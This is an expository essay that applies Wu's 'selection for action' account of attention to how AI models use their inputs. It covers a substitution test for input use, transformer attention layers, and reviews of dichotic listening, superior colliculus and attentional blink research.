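# Identifying which inputs an AI system uses: attention as selection that guides a response

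## Attention as selection of inputs that guide a response

When an artificial intelligence (AI) model answers a question, the answer usually depends on some parts of its input and not others, and people often need to know which. Suppose a lawyer gives a fifty-page lease to a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, and asks how much notice the tenant must give. The model replies "three months". It may have taken the figure from the notice clause, or from a clause on rent reviews that also mentions three months. Or it may have ignored the lease and given a period common in the documents it learned from. The reply reads the same in each case, but a lawyer who plans to use the model on a hundred more leases has good reason to care which source the model used.

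Psychologists and philosophers have studied a similar question about people under the name of attention. A pedestrian at a crossing sees a traffic light, a shop window and a dog, and steps off the kerb when the light turns green. On one influential view, attending to the light means selecting it, out of everything in sight, to guide what one does next. This view defines attention by its function and leaves open how a brain carries it out. Such a definition might also apply to machines, which take in many inputs and give particular responses. The version for machines, called the functional criterion, is that a system attends to an input if it selects that input to guide a response. Whether this gives a usable test of what a model relies on depends on what "select" and "guide" mean.

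### The many-many problem

The philosopher Wayne Wu gives the fullest account along these lines. He starts from a passage in William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890), which describes attention as the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. James wrote that this "implies withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* (2025), Wu treats the closing phrase as the core of the passage, so that attending to something means selecting it in order to deal with it. The passage also makes consciousness essential to attention, but Wu leaves that part out and allows for attention that the person does not notice.

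The link between attention and action goes back to separate work in 1987 by the psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann. Psychologists usually explained selectivity by the brain's limited capacity to process sensory input. Neumann pointed instead to limits on action, which apply however much the brain can process. Jennings, in *The Philosophical Landscape on Attention*, illustrates these limits with someone who wants to wash their hands and pour a glass of water. Both tasks need the hands, so one has to wait. The person must also settle on one way of washing, fast or slow, with the hands high or low under the tap.

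Wu generalised the point as the many-many problem in *Attention as Selection for Action* (2011). Suppose a player sees a football and a basketball and can kick either one with either leg. These two inputs and two outputs make four possible actions, but the player can perform only one at a time. To act, the player has to link one ball to one leg. On this account, attention is the input half of that link, the selection of the ball that guides the kick. Selection also applies to an object's properties, since the ball's position matters to the kick and its colour does not. It occurs in thought too. To recall the capital of Germany, a person has to draw on a memory about Germany rather than ones about France.

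More computing power would not remove the problem, because a player who could work out all four kicks at once would still have to perform just one. Similarly, a language model can process every word of a fifty-page lease, but it still has to give one answer, and most of the lease is irrelevant to that answer.

On this account, an input has to *guide* the response, not merely cause it. If the sight of the ball startles a player, the player might jerk a leg and hit it, in which case the sight caused the kick without guiding it. In the 2011 paper, Wu borrows the notion of guidance from the philosophy of action and explicitly leaves its analysis for later. Anyone who wants to apply the account to a machine needs a more definite notion.

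### A definition with two directions

In a book of 2014 Wu stated the view as a full definition: necessarily, a subject S attends to X if and only if S selects X for action. *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* separates the two claims inside the "if and only if":

- If S selects X for action, then S attends to X. (Selection is sufficient for attention.)
- If S attends to X, then S selects X for action. (Selection is necessary for attention.)

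Wu noted in a blog post, *What is Attention?* (2013), that people hesitate over the claim that attention requires selection for action. A loud bang, for example, grabs a person's attention before the person has decided to do anything about it. Wu answered that "action" covers mental acts and simple unintended behaviour, and that people typically turn towards a bang or wonder what it was. A reader of the post then described a surgical patient whose anaesthetic has failed and who lies paralysed but awake, attending to the pain and unable to act on it. Wu replied that the pain still drives thoughts, which count as responses. Perhaps they do, but each reply of this sort broadens the notion of a response, and *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* argues that the broader notion includes episodes in which nobody is attending. Sikora (2025) has since proposed a further counterexample from mindfulness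 practice, the exercise of stepping back from one's own thoughts.

Wu (2025) defends only the sufficient claim, that if a subject selects X to guide a response, the subject attends to X. Wu's main argument is that psychologists already rely on this claim whenever they run an experiment on attention. In a visual search task, for example, participants look for a target among distractors and report it, and experimenters assume that a participant who selects the target in order to report it is attending to it. Researchers also attribute attention to bees because bees can respond selectively to one location, even though bees have no neocortex, the part of the brain on which much of the research in primates concentrates. Scientists therefore already recognise the same function in very different mechanisms, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to look for it in a machine. However, Buehler denies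 in *Seeing Circles* that cognitive science accepts the sufficient claim, and some psychologists doubt that "attention" names a single thing.

A test of what a model relies on must be able to show both that the model attended to an input and that it did not. Even if Wu is right, the weaker claim supports only the first kind of finding. In the lease example, if the notice clause guided the answer, the weaker claim is enough to conclude that the system attended to that clause. If the rent review clause did not guide the answer, we can't conclude anything about attention to it, because the weaker claim covers only inputs that guide the response. But people often want the negative finding. For example, an employer who screens job applications with a model may need to establish that the applicants' sex played no part.

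One could try to defend the claim that guiding a response is necessary for attention, despite the apparent counterexamples of bangs and paralysed patients. It is simpler to set aside attention in people and define a separate notion, use, for which guiding a response is both necessary and sufficient by definition. An input that makes no difference to the response is then unused, whatever one thinks about attention.

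### Access and accessibility

Any account that ties attention to guidance also has to limit how much counts as guiding. Taylor (2015), in *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention*, argues that Wu's account counts too much as attention. A shopper buying soup acts on the sight of the cans, but also on the beliefs that the shop exchanges soup for money, that soup is nourishing and that there is some way to open the can at home. Without these beliefs the purchase would make no sense, so they too seem to guide it, yet a shopper reaching for a can is not attending to the can-opener at home.

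Wu replies that attention requires access, and that accessibility is not enough. Another of Taylor's examples shows the difference. Most readers have believed for years that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The belief was accessible all that time because they could have used it at any moment, but they access it only when it informs something they do, such as answering a quiz question. In Wu's view, the shopper's background beliefs are merely accessible during the purchase. If someone asks the shopper to explain the purchase, the shopper accesses those beliefs and only then attends to them.

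The distinction is useful for AI. A language model can access every sentence of its prompt, the text that a user gives it. It can also access its stored knowledge, the information it learned in training and can produce without finding it in the prompt. If the model can search an archive, it also has access to thousands of documents that it never opens. Showing that a model had access to some information therefore does not establish that the information informed its answer.

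This reply to Taylor is rather quick, though. Taylor claimed that the background beliefs do guide the purchase, not just that they could. Wu takes Taylor's remark that the shopper ignores these beliefs as proof that the shopper did not select them, but whether the shopper selected them is close to the point in dispute. Taylor and Wu have no agreed way to find out whether a belief guided the purchase.

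### From subjects to systems

Wu's definition deliberately refers to a subject, because Wu holds that attention belongs to a whole person or animal. A machine that sorts gumballs by size selects, and so does a single neuron that responds to one kind of stimulus, but for Wu neither attends. In a 2024 article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wu gives the light-sensitive cells of the retina as another example of something that selects without attending.

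For AI, the simplest course is to replace Wu's "subject" with "system", meaning whatever takes in the inputs and produces the response. The criterion then implies nothing about minds. The gumball sorter now meets it, because the sorter selects a ball's diameter to guide which chute the ball goes down and ignores the colour. That would be a defect in a theory of attention, but it correctly identifies which properties the sorter relies on.

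Wu's encyclopedia article also describes attention in terms of four elements: who attends, in what mode (such as by sight or from memory), to what target and for what response. The response is easy to forget when describing machines. For example, the claim "The model looks at the snow in the photograph" is incomplete without the response the snow guides, such as naming the animal or guessing the season.

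*Problems for Selection Problems* (2024), a commentary on Wu's later book *Movements of the Mind*, raises a different objection, that prior causes necessitate some intentional actions, so the agent never had several causally possible options to select among. The same is true of any computer program with no random element, since the same input always yields the same output. If selection required several possible options, such a program could never select anything. The criterion should instead depend on how the response would have differed had the input been different, which is well defined even for a fully determined system.

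Other philosophers set different conditions for attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, Christopher Mole requires that all the processes relevant to a person's task work on it in unison. Sebastian Watzl requires a process that orders the items in a mind by priority, whatever the ordering is for. Jennings requires that the subject direct or control the selection, which need not serve any action. It is hard to know what would meet these conditions in a trained AI model, whereas Wu's version requires only inputs, responses and a relation between them.

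Some AI research uses a similar idea. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats attention, in a brain or an artificial network, as selecting some features to have more influence on later processing and thereby on behaviour. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) also find that people and current models share a principle of selectivity, but they list notable differences in capacity limits, attention pathways and the role of intentions.

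### A working definition of use

We still need to replace "guide" with something we can check. In an objection that Wu discusses, the philosopher Cat Saint-Croix observes that people climbing stairs hardly ever notice the distance from one step to the next, yet often stumble when it varies slightly. Saint-Croix concluded that a person can select something for action without attending to it, and Wu answered that the attention is automatic and goes unnoticed. Both agree that the distance guides the foot, and Saint-Croix's evidence is that a change in the distance changes how the step turns out.

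The same reasoning works for a model. Let f be the model and x its input, divided into parts x₁, x₂ and so on. Choose one part, i, and an alternative value for it, a. Write x[i→a] for the input in which a replaces part i and everything else stays as it was. Then:

> The model uses part i for the response f(x), relative to the alternative a, if f(x[i→a]) differs from f(x).

The size of the difference measures how much the system uses the input. Making such a replacement and observing the result is an intervention, as in a controlled experiment.

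Much depends on the choices, as a small example shows. A program reads a student's exam marks in mathematics and history and reports their total and a result, which is "pass" if the total is at least 90. One student has 80 in mathematics and 60 in history.

| Mathematics | History | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 140 | pass |
| 80 | 40 | 120 | pass |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | fail |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | pass |
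| 40 | 40 | 80 | fail |

If we replace the history mark with 40, the total drops by 20 but the student still passes. Relative to 40, then, the program used the history mark for the total but not for the result. If we replace the mark with 0, the student fails, so relative to 0 the program did use it for the result. These findings don't conflict, because whether the history mark mattered depends on which output we consider and which other mark we compare it with.

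The result of a test also depends on how much of the input is changed at once. With 40 as the alternative, changing either mark alone leaves the result at "pass", while changing both turns it into "fail". Someone who tests the marks one at a time will therefore find that the program used neither for the result, while someone who tests them together will find that it used the pair. Overdetermination, in which two sources each suffice for a response, hides use in the same way. Testing the pair can also miss use that testing each mark would reveal. If the marks are swapped, so that mathematics becomes 60 and history 80, the total stays at 140, although either change alone would have altered it. So even if replacing a whole paragraph of a prompt makes no difference, replacing a single sentence in it still might.

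To test whether a part of the input is used, we have to compare it with a specific alternative that fits the question. For the lease, a natural choice is the same notice clause with "six months" in it. If a part counted as used whenever *some* replacement would change the response, nearly every part would count. Almost any sentence in a prompt could be replaced with an instruction to disregard the rest and answer "no", and a language model might well comply.

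Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same prompt differently on two runs. A change in a single answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the input being tested. It is better to treat the probability of a given answer, or its frequency over many runs, as the response.

Use in this sense does not exactly match attention as Wu describes it, partly because the two are measured differently. Wu measures the amount of attention by how long it lasts and how often it recurs, whereas the degree of use measures an input's effect on the response. An input that settles a decision at a glance therefore gets little attention but is used a lot, while someone can stare at an input for an hour without it changing their decision.

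Taylor's shopper shows another limit of substitution. If the shopper had believed that the can-opener was broken, they might not have bought the soup, so relative to that alternative the belief about the can-opener counts as used. Wu could object that the shopper's actual belief played no part in the choice, and that the can-opener would have come to mind only if the shopper had believed it was broken. Substitution cannot decide between these descriptions, because it shows only what happens under the new value, and both predict the same behaviour there. To separate them, one would have to look inside the system while it handles the original input.

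### Neural networks, tokens and the attention layer

Looking inside a system to find which inputs it uses is difficult with the systems that matter most. Current language models, like most programs that recognise images, are neural networks, which turn an input into a response through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using learned numbers called parameters, applies a simple further function and passes the result to the next layer. A large model has billions of parameters, and training adjusts them until the network responds correctly to a great many examples. Nobody specifies which inputs should count, so any selectivity the network has comes from the parameters acting together, and there may be no separate component that selects inputs.

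A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and after its last layer, outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of two hundred tokens is therefore two hundred responses, and a part of the prompt can matter to one response but not the next. In the lawyer's answer, "three" may depend on the notice clause, while "months" may depend on little more than the question and the word "three".

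Most language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central component is the attention layer, which mixes information between token positions. As Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, explains, the layer computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current position with the key of another to get a score for how relevant that other position is. It then turns the scores into attention weights and adds up the values in proportion to the weights. With the usual function for this step, softmax, the weight a that position i gives to position j, and the layer's output o at position i, are

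$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The sums stop at i because a model that predicts the next token may not read ahead. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, so a higher score for one position leaves a smaller share for the others. Each layer runs several of these operations, known as heads, side by side.

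Millière calls the name "attention" potentially misleading and points out that cognitive science did not directly inspire the design. The name suggests that the weights already reveal what a model attends to. Softmax gives every position it covers a weight above zero, so it varies how much each input contributes without excluding any. Other formulas come closer to outright selection. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), which trains transformers on sequences of actions, uses a variant called stick-breaking attention. It concentrates the weight on the most recent position with a high score, and when every score is either 0 or 1, it selects the most recent position that scores 1. Whether a model uses an input depends on how that input relates to the final response. Under either formula, an attention weight is a number inside one layer, and in a large model dozens of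 further layers lie between that layer and the response.

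## Two voices at once: does selection need a separate stage?

A trained network may have no separate component that selects its inputs. The same could be true of the brain, and psychologists have argued about it since the 1950s. One possibility is a selection stage, an identifiable component that passes some inputs on and blocks the others. The alternative is distributed selection, in which many parts together make the system selective and none is devoted to selection. The argument began with experiments in which people listened to two voices at once.

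### Repeating one voice and ignoring the other

Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, asked how people follow one speaker while others are talking, which Cherry called the cocktail party problem. In one set of tests, Cherry recorded the same speaker reading two passages and mixed them on one tape. Listeners had to repeat one passage and could replay the tape as often as they liked. They found this very hard and replayed some phrases ten or twenty times, but they separated almost all of the text. Since both passages had the same voice and direction, listeners had to rely on which words were likely to follow which. Cherry then built passages from 150 newspaper clichés, such as "we are on the brink of ruin". Listeners still picked out whole clichés, but took them about equally from both passages, because one cliché gives little clue to the next.

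In the better-known tests, listeners wore headphones that played a different message in each ear, which is called dichotic listening. They repeated the right-ear message aloud as it played, a task known as shadowing, and found this easy. Afterwards they could say almost nothing about the other message. When Cherry switched it from English to German partway through, they did not notice.

Cherry then varied the middle of the ignored message, using a man speaking English, a woman speaking English, a man's speech played backwards or a steady tone. He questioned each listener about the message afterwards. Listeners always recognised normal speech as speech and always noticed the tone, and they nearly always noticed the change to a woman's voice. None could identify a single word or say definitely that the language was English, and some took the backward speech for normal speech.

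These tests resemble the substitution test for use, with the listener's later report as the response. The report depended on whether the ignored voice was a man's or a woman's, but not on its words. But the listeners may have understood some of the words and forgotten them by the time Cherry asked. In another experiment, Cherry played the same recording to both ears with a long delay between them, then gradually shortened the delay. Nearly all the listeners eventually noticed that the two messages were the same, so they must have recognised words in the ear they were ignoring, although nobody had reported any when the messages differed.

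### The early filter and its repairs

In 1958 the psychologist Donald Broadbent explained such results with a selection stage. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) recounts that he compared the nervous system to a communication channel with limited capacity. An early stage takes in a great deal automatically, while a later stage can handle only a little. A filter between them chooses a message by a physical feature, such as its pitch or the ear it arrives in, and blocks everything else before the brain works out what it means. A store briefly holds sounds before they reach the filter. The textbook chapter *Concepts and Models of Selective Attention* describes one finding behind this model. People who heard different digits in each ear recalled them better one ear at a time than in order of arrival, which would have required switching the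 filter back and forth.

The filter accounts for most of what Cherry found. It also implies that changing an ignored word, but not the voice, should not affect what the listener does. But in 1959 Neville Moray put listeners' own names into the ignored message, and about a third noticed. The proportion varies between studies. In *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem*, 42 of 81 participants noticed their name, and drinking alcohol made no difference.

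In *Attention: Some Theoretical Considerations*, Deutsch and Deutsch (1963) objected to keeping the filter by supposing that it gives a person's name special priority. To pick out a name, a filter has to recognise words, which is the work it was supposed to save. They also cited a 1960 experiment in which Anne Treisman told listeners to repeat whatever came into one ear, then swapped the two messages between the ears midway. Just after the swap, listeners tended to follow the original message into the other ear, and they did so more often when its next words were easy to predict.

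Treisman proposed that the filter weakens the ignored message without blocking it. In this theory, called attenuation, a person recognises a word only when the signal exceeds that word's threshold. A person's own name has a permanently low threshold, and context briefly lowers the threshold for words that are likely to come next, so even a faint signal may be enough for the person to recognise them.

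Deutsch and Deutsch instead proposed a late-selection theory, in which the brain analyses every message fully and then selects the most important. They compared this to finding the tallest boy in a group by lowering a light board onto the boys' heads. The board comes to rest on the tallest, so nobody has to measure the boys or compare them in pairs. Similarly, each signal in the brain would push a shared level up to the height of its own importance, and only a signal that reached the level would affect movement or memory.

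From 1995 onwards, Nilli Lavie argued that early and late selection both occur, depending on how demanding the main task is. Her load theory holds that people process whatever they can until their perceptual capacity runs out. In her visual experiments, people looked for a target letter while ignoring another letter off to one side. The ignored letter slowed their answers when the target was easy to find, but had little effect when they had to find the target among many other letters.

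The theories make different predictions about the ignored message:

| Theory | What happens to the ignored message | Does changing one of its words affect the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Early filter | The filter blocks it before the brain works out its meaning | No |
| Attenuation | The filter weakens it | Only if one of the words has a low threshold, such as the listener's name |
| Late selection | The brain analyses it fully | Only if one of the words is important enough to win |
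| Load theory | The brain analyses it as far as spare capacity allows | It can if the main task is easy, but not if it is demanding |

The early filter and late selection theories predict the same speech for ordinary words, because a listener who understood every ignored word could shadow the other ear just as well as one who understood none. To tell the theories apart, researchers needed a more sensitive measure than the listener's speech. The Open University's teaching material on attention describes an experiment in which Corteen and Wood paired certain words with electric shocks, then later played those words to the ignored ear and measured the electrical response of the listener's skin. Listeners remembered nothing of the ignored message, but their skin responded to each of the shock words. It also responded to new words from the same category, so the listeners had processed the words'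 meaning, not just their sound.

Reaction times can also reveal an effect. In 2024, Li and Lee had people sort words into categories while sped-up names played as a distraction. People sorted more slowly when they heard their own name than when they heard someone else's. The comparison is clean because it only substitutes one name for another.

A shock word may therefore count as used for the skin response even though it doesn't change what the listener says. These findings are hard to explain if a filter blocks all meaning. Defenders of the filter can reply that listeners sometimes switch attention briefly to the other ear, which is difficult to rule out.

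### Selecting to keep an action coherent

Broadbent and Lavie both explain selection by a shortage of processing capacity, whereas Allport and Neumann explain it by limits on action. A person who is shadowing one message can speak only one message at a time, so they have to keep the other out of what they say, however much of it they understand.

González de la Torre and colleagues report two further complaints about the capacity explanation. The first is that it is nearly circular, because a mechanism that lets only some information past a bottleneck is hard to distinguish from the bottleneck itself. The second, from Allport, is that researchers looked for an upper limit on processing and found only that particular tasks interfere with each other when people do them at the same time.

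A stage that protects a limited processor has to come before that processor, but if selection keeps an action coherent, it can happen anywhere between the ear and the mouth, and in several places at once.

In 1995 the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed a theory of this kind, called biased competition. Objects in view compete for the response of neurons and for control of behaviour. A bright or sudden object has an advantage because it produces a stronger signal, but the person's current goal can favour a different one. Because brain areas are connected, an object with an advantage in one area gains an advantage in the others, until most of them are processing the same object. No separate mechanism has to compare the objects and choose one. Desimone and Duncan called attention "an emergent property of many neural mechanisms", some of which also have other functions.

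Hand movements offer some evidence against a separate selection stage. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *No one knows what attention is*, review experiments in which the hand's path to a target bends towards or away from other objects, depending on when they appear and how conspicuous they are. If selection finished before the movement began, the hand should travel straight to the target. Apparently the objects are still competing for selection while the arm is moving.

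### Suppressing the superior colliculus

If the brain has a selection stage, disabling it should leave an animal able to see and move but unable to act on the right object. Disabling the superior colliculus, a small structure on the roof of the midbrain, has roughly this effect. The colliculus on each side of the brain maps the opposite half of the visual field, so researchers can inject a drug that temporarily suppresses one part of the map.

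*Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention* (Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon, 2013) reviews several such experiments. In one, monkeys had to follow a moving target with their eyes and ignore a moving distracter. Suppression cut their correct choices from 66% to 15% when the target was in the affected part of the visual field, and raised them from 71% to 96% when the distracter was there instead. In another experiment, monkeys kept their eyes still and reported which way a marked patch of dots was moving, while a second patch served as a decoy. When the marked patch was in the affected region, the monkeys could still judge motion, but they tended to report the decoy's direction.

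Richard Krauzlis and colleagues conclude that the colliculus contributes to attention by a mechanism independent of the signals of attention in the visual cortex. When a monkey attends to a moving patch, neurons in the cortical areas that process motion normally respond to it more strongly, and researchers had treated this boost as a signature of attention. In 2012 Alexandre Zénon and Krauzlis recorded from two of these areas, MT and MST, while they suppressed the colliculus. The monkeys became much worse at detecting changes in the patch they were supposed to attend to, but the neurons still responded to it more strongly.

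The result counts against treating the cortical boost as the selector, since the boost was present when the patch failed to guide the response. It also does not show that the colliculus is the selector. Suppressing part of the brain can show that a task depends on that part, but other parts may be just as necessary. Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, found that suppressing the frontal eye fields, at the front of the cortex, could also impair attention. They used changes in eye movements to compare how strongly they had suppressed each region, and by that measure, suppressing the colliculus half as much as the frontal eye fields was enough to impair attention.

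Later work has also made the colliculus look less separate from the cortex. *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention* (Xia, Chen and colleagues) reports that the boost in visual cortex depends on the frontal eye fields. These in turn depend partly on the colliculus. *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons* (Katz and Krauzlis, 2025) reports that suppressing the colliculus weakened attention signals there. In *Attention-related LFP power in macaque FEF and fSTS*, Folkert, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) found that one such signal fell by about half, while the matching signal in an area of the temporal cortex hardly changed. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* reports a similar dependence in the caudate, one of a group of deep brain structures that help control movement.

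A stronger candidate for a selection stage comes from mice. Ninad Kothari points out in an article by OneNeuro (2026) that birds and fish can focus on one thing without a highly developed prefrontal cortex, so Kothari and colleagues looked for an older mechanism. They silenced a group of inhibitory neurons in the brainstem while mice responded to a signal straight ahead and ignored a distracting one to the side. The mice became highly distractible, although they could still see the signals and make the movements. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Ancient Brainstem Neurons Discovered to Control Attention*, describes these neurons as a specialised site for selecting targets by priority. They appear to do this by controlling how the colliculus represents competing objects. This is good evidence that mice rely on a specialised component to select between places in view, but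 we can infer little from it about how a person selects one of two voices, and even less about how a person selects one of several memories.

### What the word "attention" explains

Some researchers doubt that "attention" is a useful term. Hommel and colleagues would stop using it for any particular system in the brain. They argue that it covers too many abilities, from searching a scene to doing two tasks at once, for one mechanism to explain. Psychologists also use the word for both the selectivity they want to explain and its supposed cause. Hommel and colleagues propose to start from mechanisms that researchers already understand and work out how much selectivity those mechanisms account for.

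*Visual Attention in Crisis* describes how Rosenholtz banned the word "attention" from the lab for a year and came to think that the field needs a new framework. The standard theory treats attention as a gate that, in its simplest form, admits one thing at a time to the later stages of vision. To account for new findings, researchers have added diffuse attention, attention to features and several simultaneous spotlights, without saying clearly how these fit together. Two standard methods, measuring how hard a visual search is and measuring how well people do a task alongside a second one, give different answers about which tasks need attention. Rosenholtz traces much of this disagreement to peripheral vision, which jumbles objects that are close together. Search displays tend to be more crowded, so an item can be hard to find because peripheral vision gives poor information about it, even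 if no gate has shut it out.

In the substitution test, the response stays the same whether the system discarded the input or never registered it clearly. A negative result therefore shows that the system did not use the input, but not that any process selected against it.

Some thirty commentaries appeared with Rosenholtz's article in 2025. In *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, Wu (2025) agrees that researchers should often avoid calling attention a mechanism, but attributes the crisis to the many vague mechanisms called attention. Wu holds that attention needs explaining and does not itself explain anything. *There is no such thing as attention* (2011) had already argued that psychologists mistake attention, an effect, for a cause. Other commentators similarly described attention as the outcome of many constraints on perception and action.

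Chapman, Addleman and Störmer (2025) argue in *In defense of attention*, however, that the concept is still needed to explain how perception copes with limited capacity. In their view, theories based only on tasks and decisions cannot explain how attention changes perception itself. If they are right, a selective mechanism operates within perception, before any decision. Wu could accept such a mechanism as part of the explanation of attention. Chapman and colleagues' dispute with Rosenholtz is harder to resolve, because it depends on how many perceptual effects remain after accounting for the task and the quality of the visual information.

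The functional criterion fits best with treating attention as an outcome. Suppose the lawyer's model takes the notice period from the notice clause. Saying that it did so because it attended to the clause would explain nothing, since on this criterion attending to the clause is the same as selecting it to guide the answer. An explanation would have to describe the mechanism, which the criterion doesn't specify. A machine that blocked one voice at the input and a machine that let two voices compete throughout processing could respond identically to every substitution. Both would then count as attending to the same inputs under the criterion.

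Where selection happens still matters to anyone who wants to rule an input out. If an early stage completely blocks an input, nothing after that stage can use it, whatever the other inputs are. Distributed selection doesn't guarantee this, so an ignored input may have no effect in a hundred tests and then affect the response in the next one, just as listeners sometimes notice their own name in a voice they are ignoring.

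## Judging average size: can an input guide a response without attention?

Psychologists who study listening usually infer what people attended to from what they repeated or reported. This inference is reliable only if an input that guides a response also has the person's attention. Wu holds that it always does. The philosopher Denis Buehler disagrees, and much of their dispute concerns an experiment in which people judged the average size of circles.

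### The attentional blink

The experiment relies on the attentional blink, a brief lapse that follows noticing something. In a typical version, people watch a stream of characters appear in one place on a screen, about ten a second. Most are digits, but two are letters, which people have to report at the end. They often miss the second letter if it appears roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds after the first. According to *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function*, people typically report the first letter with over 85% accuracy, and they miss the second most often when it appears 200 to 300 milliseconds later.

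People can usually report the second letter when the experimenters tell them to ignore the first, so it is not too faint or too brief to see. Oddly, the blink tends not to occur when the second letter follows the first within about 100 milliseconds. The blink is robust enough that Sharabas, Varlet and Grootswagers (2023), in *An online browser-based attentional blink replication using visual objects*, found it in people who took part online, where researchers have much less control over timing.

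Buehler reviews three explanations of why people miss the second target. In the first, from 1992, attention works like a gate that opens for the first target and then closes for a while, so that later items can't interfere. In the second, from 1995, people briefly recognise every item, but they need attention to store an item in working memory, and the first target is still occupying their attention. In the third, from 2005, people lose control of the filter that picks out targets and so select the wrong items. All three imply that people miss the second target because they fail to attend to it.

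*Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception* cites evidence that the brain processes missed targets quite extensively, much as listeners' brains processed the shock words in the ignored ear. The evidence comes from brain recordings and from the influence of missed targets on later responses.

### The circles

Joo, Shin and colleagues (2009) replaced the second letter with circles in *On the nature of the stimulus information necessary for estimating mean size*. People watched a stream of capital letters that contained a single digit. After the digit, one group of circles appeared on the left and another on the right, and people judged which group had the larger average size. In one of the two conditions, they also had to report the digit.

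A new display appeared every 71 milliseconds, and the circles came one, three, four, seven or ten displays after the digit. The blink should have been near its strongest at three and four displays, or about 210 and 280 milliseconds. Yet people were right 69.0% of the time when they also reported the digit and 68.9% when they did not, and the delay made no difference. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy could have fallen well below 69%.

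Buehler argues that the circles guided people's answers even though people cannot attend to a second target during the blink. From this, Buehler concludes that an input can guide a response without attention, so selecting something for a task is not sufficient for attending to it. Buehler's main aim is to show that scientists who run such studies treat inattentive selection as a real possibility, not to refute Wu with one experiment. If scientists do treat it that way, Wu cannot claim that the science of attention already assumes the opposite.

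Wu replies that Buehler has overlooked the word "focused" in Joo and colleagues' conclusion that information about size "remains available even in the absence of focused attention". Psychologists distinguish focused attention to a single item, such as a letter or face, from distributed attention to a property of a whole group. Joo and colleagues write that people judge average size best with distributed attention, and in their control experiment, attention to localised targets did blink. On Wu's reading, the digit took up people's focused attention, and they judged the circles with distributed attention, which does not blink.

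This is a convincing interpretation of what Joo and colleagues meant. But Wu also says that researchers identify distributed attention by the kind of target people select for the task. If distributed attention is just selecting an average in order to report it, then people had it by definition whenever they judged the circles correctly, and no score in the experiment could have counted against Wu's view.

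Chong and Treisman, in *Attentional spread in the statistical processing of visual displays*, found that people could more easily combine judging average size with a task that needs distributed attention than with one that needs focused attention. Because the accompanying task controls how people spread their attention, this evidence for distributed attention doesn't depend on the size judgment itself.

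Kimchi and Sabary (2025), in *Ensemble perception requires attention*, tested what happens when people have no reason to attend to the circles. Participants saw two brief displays and judged whether a small central pattern of black and white squares had changed. Around it were 32 circles. On every trial, some of the circles changed size, but the average size changed on only half the trials. If people registered the average, a change in it should have made them more accurate when the correct answer was "different" and less accurate when it was "same". Kimchi and Sabary found no such effect. Afterwards, only 12 of 22 participants could say whether the average had changed on the last trial, about what guessing would produce. Another group, who attended to the circles, were right 71% of the time.

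In a version with tilted lines, people who attended to the lines detected a change in their average tilt on 92% of trials, but the same change still had no effect on people judging the central pattern. Kimchi and Sabary conclude that people need attention to perceive averages. They add that participants in a two-task experiment know that both displays matter and probably spare some attention for the second. This would apply to Joo's participants, which supports Wu's view.

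The question remains open, though. People may have to intend to judge an average before they compute one, and nobody in the main task had that intention. Kimchi and Sabary also list studies on both sides, including one in which the blink impaired judgments of several faces' average expression. Mattei (2025), in *Beyond the Blink*, explains the conflicting results by the complexity of the tasks and the limits of peripheral vision rather than lapses of attention. Vanunu and Ratcliff (2025), in *The interplay between selective attention and summary statistics*, argue instead that averaging and selective attention depend on each other.

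Researchers disagree about which circles guide such answers. Myczek and Simons argued in 2008 that people could do the task by focusing on a few of them. Chong, Joo and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical processing*, replied that people estimated the average significantly worse from a small sample than from the whole display. Joo's 2009 study also found that judgments got worse when the researchers made some circles invisible, which suggests that those circles normally contribute.

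### A brain signal as an independent sign

Buehler also looks for a sign of attention that doesn't depend on how people perform a task. Researchers can record electrical activity at the scalp and average it over many trials, starting when an item appears. One part of the resulting wave, the N2pc, is a difference in activity between the two sides of the back of the head. Researchers widely treat it as a sign that the person has selected an item on one side of the display.

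In a 2006 experiment that Buehler describes, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had people compare two digits and then report where a coloured square had a gap. When people had to do both tasks, the N2pc signal for the square disappeared. Buehler proposes that a signal like this could eventually override behavioural evidence. If people used an input while the signal was missing, they would have used it without attention. He admits that, as far as he knows, nobody has recorded the signal during the circle task, and that in the 2006 experiment it vanished completely only when the first task was demanding.

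Wu objects that the N2pc occurs only with certain displays. It is a difference between the two sides of the head, so researchers can measure it only if something distinguishes the left of the display from the right. In the classic blink experiment everything appears in the centre, so there can be no N2pc even for the first letter, which people report correctly. If a missing N2pc meant missing attention, people would attend to nothing in that experiment, and it could not show attention lapsing after the first letter.

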